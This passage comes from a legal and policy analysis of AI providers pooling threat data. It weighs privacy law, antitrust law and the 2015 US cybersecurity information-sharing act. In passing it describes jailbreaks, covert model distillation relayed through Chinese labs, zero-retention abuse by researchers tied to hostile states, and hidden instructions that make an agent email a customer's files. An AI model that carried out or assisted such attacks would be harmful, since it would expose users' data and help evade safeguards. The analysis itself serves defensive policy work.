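One exception is consent, which a provider could ask for in its terms of service, though a court might not accept a vague clause about "partners" as permission to send chats to competitors. Another allows disclosure needed to protect the provider's own rights or property. That could cover asking another company for help responding to an attack on the provider's systems, but it fits less well when the provider warns a competitor about a danger to that competitor. Providers can also report child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse, and can tell a government agency about an emergency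 involving a danger of death or serious injury. The emergency exception doesn't cover telling another AI company.

The Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so a prompt without names still counts, while a weekly total almost certainly doesn't. A fingerprint might count because its purpose is to preserve meaning, but courts haven't settled that.

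It is also unsettled whether the Act covers AI chats. It applies to two kinds of service offered to the public: those that let users send or receive communications, and those that store or process data for customers. A chatbot resembles the second kind because it processes what people send it. But the Act protects that data only if the provider holds it solely to provide storage or processing and isn't authorised to access it for other services. A provider that trains new models on customers' chats may not meet those conditions. In 2024 a California appeals court applied similar reasoning to Snap and Meta, because both could use people's content for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision.

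There is another reason to doubt that an AI company provides the first kind of service. In 2005 a federal court ruled that the airline JetBlue wasn't a communications provider merely because customers sent information to its website. An AI company could likewise argue that its users are communicating with the company itself. On the other hand, people use chatbots much as they use e-mail and online documents, and a business that builds a chatbot on another company's model is more like a customer storing its users' messages with that company.

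If the Act doesn't apply, providers have more freedom to pool prompts, but users lose a legal barrier between their chats and the government. State privacy laws and the provider's own promises would still apply. If officials told a company what to look for, a court might treat the company as the government's agent, and the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches could then apply. A separate cybersecurity law has also let companies share threat data if they first remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

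### Contracts that leave no prompt to share

Suppose the nurse had used a chatbot that her hospital built on the provider's model. Under the GDPR, the hospital would normally decide how her data are used, and the provider would have to follow its instructions. If the provider sent her prompt to a pool for its own purposes, it would become legally responsible for that use and would probably break its contract.

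Such restrictions can prevent even services within one company from sharing prompts. Gill and colleagues cite the GDPR and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as reasons why Microsoft and similar companies keep services separate. They say these laws prohibit sharing prompts, which overstates the GDPR's restrictions. The GDPR allows sharing on certain grounds, but storing prompts separately is simpler than establishing those grounds for each pair of services.

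With zero data retention, the provider has no stored prompt to share. The guardrail can still block a request as it arrives, so the provider may be able to count the trigger. The provider could also compute a fingerprint of the prompt before deleting the text, but a customer who paid for zero retention might reasonably object to the provider keeping a code designed to recognise the prompt later.

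The four versions of the nurse's record therefore have quite different prospects:

| Version | EU law | Stored Communications Act, if it applies | Zero-retention contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Needs a ground for sharing health data | The prompt needs an exception | No stored prompt |
| Redacted prompt | Usually still personal data | Still counts as contents | No stored prompt |
| Fingerprint | Personal for the sender and probably for members | Unsettled | Possible only if the contract allows it |
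| Weekly count | Usually anonymous if large or noisy | Almost certainly allowed | Often possible |

Anthropic argued in September 2026 that some users exploit zero-retention terms. The covert platform behind the planned chikungunya experiments used a zero-retention service to hide what its scientists were asking. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the scientists continued to access Claude through partners with zero retention. According to Anthropic, researchers with ties to hostile states routinely abuse these terms, among other methods. It concludes that to offer advanced biology capabilities safely, providers need to retain some data and know who their users are and where they work.

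Anthropic was also able to review 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states only because it had retained the data. It found about 35 research projects, but most were ordinary civilian science, so the search exposed innocent researchers to scrutiny because of where they worked. Anthropic doesn't say how many zero-retention customers, or what share of them, it has caught abusing the service.

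Zero retention protects privacy because nobody can steal, demand or misuse text that no longer exists. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in copyright lawsuits. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its zero-retention customers, since it had not stored their text. A court can override a promise to handle stored chats carefully, so such a promise doesn't give a hospital the same protection.

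Companies could keep zero retention for most work and require storage only for the most dangerous capabilities, while checking who uses those capabilities. As a compromise, they could also keep the logs in the customer's own systems and send alerts there, as Anthropic has begun to do for some businesses. This would keep the nurse's words from the provider and the pool, but it could reveal to her employer that she has HIV.

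### Other people's data in flagged traffic

Flagged traffic can also contain information about people who have never used the provider's service. Anthropic found that the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the replies to train their own models. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days. Its customers received Claude's answers but thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi.

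One customer, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded data on one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Another, an engineer building a system for a state-owned company, revealed internal code and working login details from several businesses. DeepSeek relayed similar material, including login details for a Russian government database and requests from engineers building a police system that used national ID numbers.

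The person on the cameras had no dealings with Moonshot or Anthropic, and couldn't have known that either company held the data. If Anthropic had sent the full requests to other providers as evidence of illicit distillation, it would have spread the surveillance data further. Removing names might not have hidden someone whose movements were recorded in such detail. A pool of full prompts could also accumulate working passwords, making it an attractive target.

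Relaying is easy to do and hard for customers to notice, so a provider that bans a relay account should not assume that the person who wrote a prompt broke any rule. In distillation cases, members could usually share account details, timing and the attackers' added instructions without sharing the customers' conversations.

### When the flag is wrong

A mistaken flag can do lasting damage even when companies don't pool their data. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2022 that Google had closed a father's account after its software flagged photographs he had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost his e-mail, his phone number and years of photographs. If Google had shared the flag with other companies, he might have lost accounts there too, and clearing his name with the police would not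 have removed the shared record.

The nurse could face similar trouble if her provider reported her as a possible poisoner. Under the GDPR's recitals, companies may report possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases, but a continuous feed to the police is harder to justify. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a private company such as Meta can't, in principle, rely on legitimate interests to share data for preventing and prosecuting crime, because that task is unrelated to its business. The GDPR's special limits on data about criminal offences could also apply to a shared list of suspected poisoners.

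Sharing less information, which the GDPR calls minimisation, would prevent many of these harms. The pool could start with counts and allow account details only after a person had reviewed the case. Lantern already requires such a review for its signals.

Deletion dates limit how long a mistake can hurt someone. Suppose members wrongly flag 500 people a month and the pool never corrects the records:

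records kept for 24 months: 500 × 24 = 12,000 people under suspicion at any time

records kept for 3 months: 500 × 3 = 1,500 people

Keeping records for three months instead of two years reduces the number of people under false suspicion as much as cutting mistakes to one-eighth would. However, the pool would no longer have records of an attacker who returned after four months. It could keep records of confirmed attackers for longer if someone had reviewed the evidence.

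Independent auditors could estimate how many flags are wrong by reviewing a random sample. If they found 20 mistakes in 400 flags, the error rate would be about 5%, with a likely range of 3% to 7%. But they would need the original prompts, so a provider would have to keep a small protected sample or let auditors review the prompts before deleting them. Prompts from zero-retention customers would be missing, so the audit couldn't show whether guardrails made more mistakes for those customers.

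A person who appeals successfully also needs the correction to reach every member. The GDPR requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to inform each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Companies that jointly decide how a pool works must agree who answers users' requests, but users can exercise their GDPR rights against any of them. The nurse could therefore complain to her own provider even if another member had repeated the false suspicion. A pool should log who receives each record from the start, because it can't withdraw a record without knowing who received it.

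The nurse also has some protection against automatic bans. The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, because lenders relied heavily on its automated scores. A pool that produced a risk score for each user might fall under the same rule if members banned people largely because of that score. It is uncertain whether losing access to a chatbot is serious enough, though losing one needed for work might be. If the rule applies but the law still allows the automated decision, the person can usually demand a human review and contest the result.

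These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know they were flagged. Telling every suspect immediately would warn real attackers. A provider could instead wait until it had finished investigating the campaign, then tell users what it had shared and with whom. It could set a maximum delay, such as 90 days, and require an independent reviewer to approve any extension.

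## Antitrust law and the US information-sharing statute

A pool that met every privacy rule could still break antitrust law, because its members compete for the same customers. If the security staff of five AI companies talk every week, they could learn which rival plans to raise its prices or which large customer is unhappy, and each company might then compete less hard.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend the agreement by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

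It is illegal for two AI companies to agree to charge the same price for access to their models, even if the price is low. If they instead exchange jailbreak prompts and each retrains its own guardrail, a plaintiff would first have to show that the exchange substantially harmed competition. The companies could then point to its benefits, and the plaintiff could reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved them too. A lawsuit would probably fail at the first step, because improving the guardrails doesn't make customers pay more.

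The companies might not be able to rely on safety as a benefit, though. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case to argue that agencies shouldn't let other kinds of benefit offset harm to competition. The companies would do better to argue that secure models are better products.

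Even a weak antitrust case is expensive to defend, and a company that loses a private suit pays three times the damage it caused plus the other side's legal fees. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The suit doesn't concern threat data, but it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to be wary of any regular contact among them.

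### From shared signatures to joint bans

The legal risk depends on what members exchange and whether they also agree on how to act:

| What members share or decide | Example | Antitrust risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical signatures | A jailbreak prompt or its fingerprint | Low | Leave out product plans |
| Usage volumes | Daily triggers for each product | Moderate | Share rates, or only the pool's total |
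| Customer identities | Account details of a suspected attacker | Higher | Share only reviewed cases |
| Joint bans | An agreement to refuse someone service | Highest | Let each company decide alone |

Trigger counts look technical, but they can reveal how much business a company does. Suppose a provider reports 500,000 triggers a day, and its competitors know that its guardrail flags about 0.05% of traffic:

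requests = 500,000 ÷ 0.0005 = 1 billion a day

Competitors could follow the growth of a new product week by week and adjust their prices. Reporting the number of triggers per million requests, or using secure aggregation, would hide the volume.

When a provider shares a list of suspected attackers, it also shows competitors who some of its customers are. The details of a fraudster with a stolen credit card have little commercial value to them. But if the list names a large software company whose employees keep triggering a guardrail, competitors learn which provider the company uses and perhaps how heavily it uses the service.

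US courts have allowed competitors to share some warnings about dishonest customers. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about builders who abused their contracts to get more cement than they were entitled to. AI companies could use this precedent to defend warning each other about false identities or stolen payment cards, as long as they don't also agree on what to do about the people involved.

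Such an agreement could be a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts have treated boycotts as automatically illegal mainly when the companies have market power or control something their victim needs to compete. The largest AI providers might fit that description, particularly if they banned a start-up that competes with them.

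An older case is even less favorable to companies worried about distillation. In the 1930s, American dress designers jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the designers in 1941, holding that the copying would not have justified the boycott even if it had been unlawful. AI companies that jointly cut off a customer for copying their models could face the same ruling.

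Lantern's rule that every company must review a signal and make its own decision therefore protects companies as well as users. A pool that required members to ban everyone on a list would turn separate decisions into an agreement. Even without that requirement, five bans within an hour of one warning could look coordinated, so each company should record what it checked and which of its own rules the user broke.

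### US guidance since 2014

Cybersecurity companies have had similar worries. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in 2014 that some companies hesitated to share threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. That April, the agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing," reasoning that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. This reasoning applies well to jailbreak prompts, but not to lists of business customers.

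The agencies also had general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, which described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. In December 2024, they voted to withdraw these guidelines as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the agencies had offered no replacement.

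In February 2026, the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance and, according to ProMarket, asked specifically about emerging technologies and data sharing. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security reported in August that they had issued nothing on AI security. Experts on the Chamber's panel were still asking for guidance in mid-November, so the agencies had apparently not issued any by then. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

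Companies can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow when researchers have just found a dangerous flaw. The delay would matter less for a permanent pool, because its founders could describe the rules once and wait for an answer before starting.

### Distillation and the safe-harbour debate

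Many AI companies and some legal scholars want a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from antitrust claims if they meet certain conditions. Their best evidence comes from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress in June 2026. Just Security quotes him as saying that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. The members had not discussed how to counter it.

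This is consistent with the April report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation. The companies appear to have started comparing evidence but not to have planned a joint response. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

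Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this caution comes from antitrust law. They can't read the companies' legal advice, and the companies have a reason to emphasise the legal obstacle because they would benefit from an exemption. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

Supporters of a safe harbour reply that legal uncertainty does damage even if the companies would eventually win in court. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm comes from companies narrowing, delaying or never beginning projects. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their joint safety tests in 2025 to released models for fear of regulators. The investment firm a16z (2026) told the agencies that unclear rules are hardest on small companies, which may have to drop a useful project because they can't afford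 an investigation. New guidance would help only partly, because it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

Sceptics, including the practising lawyer Miller in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, answer that existing law already leaves room for narrow security sharing. Most of the experts on the Chamber's panel opposed a formal exemption, and many of them preferred guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

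After Anthropic's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, Ferguson said more bluntly in a speech that a company seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption was asking for barriers that would protect it from competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

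Ferguson and the Chamber's experts were discussing agreements to slow development, which would limit what customers can buy, whereas exchanging jailbreak prompts would not. Their objections apply more strongly to rules on who may join a pool. If the largest providers warned only each other, their models would become safer than those of smaller competitors for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Business customers might then buy only from members. Open membership would reduce this problem but make leaks more likely.

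Distillation is a difficult case for both sides because it threatens both safety and revenue. Meserole points out that it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, so stopping it can keep hacking tools away from criminals. But major providers' terms also forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models. An American start-up might train a cheap coding assistant on answers from several providers. If those providers shared its account details and all banned it, they would be stopping an ordinary competitor with the same tools they use against foreign labs.

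The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July, would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. These risks include distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that significantly threatens national security, help with chemical or biological weapons, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would probably cover a jailbreak that produced instructions for a nerve agent, but not one that produced romance scams.

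The bill would give companies a defence in court, so they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. Only an insubstantial part of what they did could serve another purpose. That could be hard to prove in distillation cases, since every ban also protects the company's income. Companies would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information they received.

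*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, states that boycotts would stay illegal. The bill's text is less clear. It rules out boycotts under its information-sharing exemption, but a separate exemption would let companies agree to limit the "use" of AI if they first notified the Justice Department. Companies might argue that a joint ban on a foreign lab falls under the second.

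Google and Health-ISAC support the bill. The Just Security article also favours it, and its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026). The bill would remove antitrust liability but not change privacy law.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The model for the bill is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed 20 months after the agencies' joint statement. The Act is separate from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, which has the same initials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act lets companies voluntarily share information about cyber threats with each other and with the government. It protects them from antitrust claims and other lawsuits over that sharing, and exempts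 what they send from public-records laws.

The permission to share applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it can override other federal and state restrictions. Before sharing a record, companies must check it and remove any personal information that they know identifies someone and that isn't directly related to the threat. A company could leave an attacker's e-mail address in a record, but it would usually have to remove the name of a customer whose account the attacker had stolen.

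The Act doesn't permit boycotts, price fixing, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition. A company could therefore send a competitor a malicious internet address under the Act's protection, but the Act wouldn't protect an agreement between the two companies to ban the customer behind the address. The 2026 bill has a similar list of prohibited conduct but leaves out exchanges of customer lists and competitive plans.

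### Is a jailbreak a "cyber threat indicator"?

The Act protects companies only when they share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures, such as a rule for detecting an attack. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information necessary to describe or identify one of several things, including "a method of defeating a security control". A jailbreak seems to qualify as such a method only if the guardrail it defeats is a security control, which the same law defines as a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information.

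A guardrail that stops an agent from leaking files clearly protects a system's information, but one that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison mainly protects people outside the system. The provider could argue that a jailbreak compromises the model's integrity by making it do what its operator forbade. An opponent could answer that the jailbreak changed no software, damaged no data and revealed no secret. No court appears to have settled the question, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI.

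| Activity | Does it fit the Act's definitions? |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make an agent e-mail a customer's files to an attacker | Yes, because it breaches confidentiality |
| A jailbreak makes a chatbot write malware | Probably, because the malware may damage a computer system |
| A jailbreak produces instructions for a poison | Doubtful, because no system or data need come to harm |
| A lab uses thousands of false accounts to distil a model | Uncertain, because the lab copies answers that the service gives to any customer |

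The definition of a "cybersecurity threat" also excludes any action that "solely" violates a consumer term of service or licensing agreement. Someone who talks a chatbot into writing crude insults may break only the provider's terms, in which case the exclusion would apply. It wouldn't apply to someone who used a stolen access key, because that goes beyond breaking the terms. A lab that distils a model through a business account may also fall outside the exclusion, which covers only consumer terms, but its conduct would still have to meet the rest of the definition.

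The exclusion may matter less than it seems, because it appears only in the definition of a cybersecurity threat, and companies may also share indicators to protect a system from a "security vulnerability". A provider could therefore describe a jailbreak as a vulnerability in its guardrail, whatever the user's intentions. That argument again depends on whether the guardrail counts as a security control.

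Experts disagree about how broadly the Act applies. Felstead sees some merit in applying its existing wording to exchanges between AI companies but recommends an express provision. Just Security considers the Act too focused on traditional cybersecurity, and the bill's sponsors say that no equivalent protection exists for AI threats. All three want new legislation, so none has much reason to read the Act broadly.

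Whether a jailbreak prompt counts as an indicator under the 2015 Act may matter more for privacy than for antitrust, because exchanging such prompts is unlikely to break antitrust law anyway. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it normally stops a provider from giving a customer's prompt to a competitor. The 2015 Act could override that restriction if the prompt counted as an indicator, but it wouldn't override European privacy law.

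Even read generously, the Act wouldn't protect a feed of raw triggers, because an indicator must be necessary to describe or identify a threat or weakness, and most triggers come from harmless activity. The Act fits a pool better if analysts confirm an attack before sharing the prompt, the method or the attacker's address.

### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Lawmakers revived it about six weeks later, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again before a spending law extended it to 30 September 2026.

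At the start of September 2026, Congress passed another stopgap, with a new expiry date of 11 December. The bill still needed the president's signature when the House approved it, according to The IT Nerd (2026) in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*. It then became law and was keeping the protections in place as of 2 November, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

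Business groups are campaigning for Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date.

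Sharing done before a lapse stays protected, but companies that continue during one take a risk. A pool that relied on the Act would have faced four expiry dates in less than 15 months. Its members would need to decide in advance whether to stop sharing during a lapse, share less, or continue under ordinary antitrust law. In a long-term renewal, Congress could also add a sentence or two saying whether AI guardrails count as security controls, which would settle much of the uncertainty.

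### How EU competition law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. As in the US, some agreements are so harmful by nature that regulators needn't prove their effects. But companies can try to justify any agreement by showing that it brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. They normally have to judge this for themselves, and can face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they get it wrong. EU cybersecurity law encourages companies to exchange threat information but gives them no general antitrust exemption like the one in the 2015 Act.

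In a comparable European case in 2006, the Court of Justice considered a Spanish register through which banks shared customers' credit records. It ruled that such a register doesn't normally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the records don't reveal which bank made each loan, and all lenders can join on equal terms. A pool of the few largest AI providers might fail the first condition, and with so few members it would be hard to hide which one had supplied a record. Admitting smaller providers on equal terms would help with both problems and meet the third condition.

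European regulators have also punished cooperation on technical matters. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. AI companies could exchange jailbreaks in a way that was very different from this, but an agreement to limit how strict their guardrails could be would be much harder to defend.
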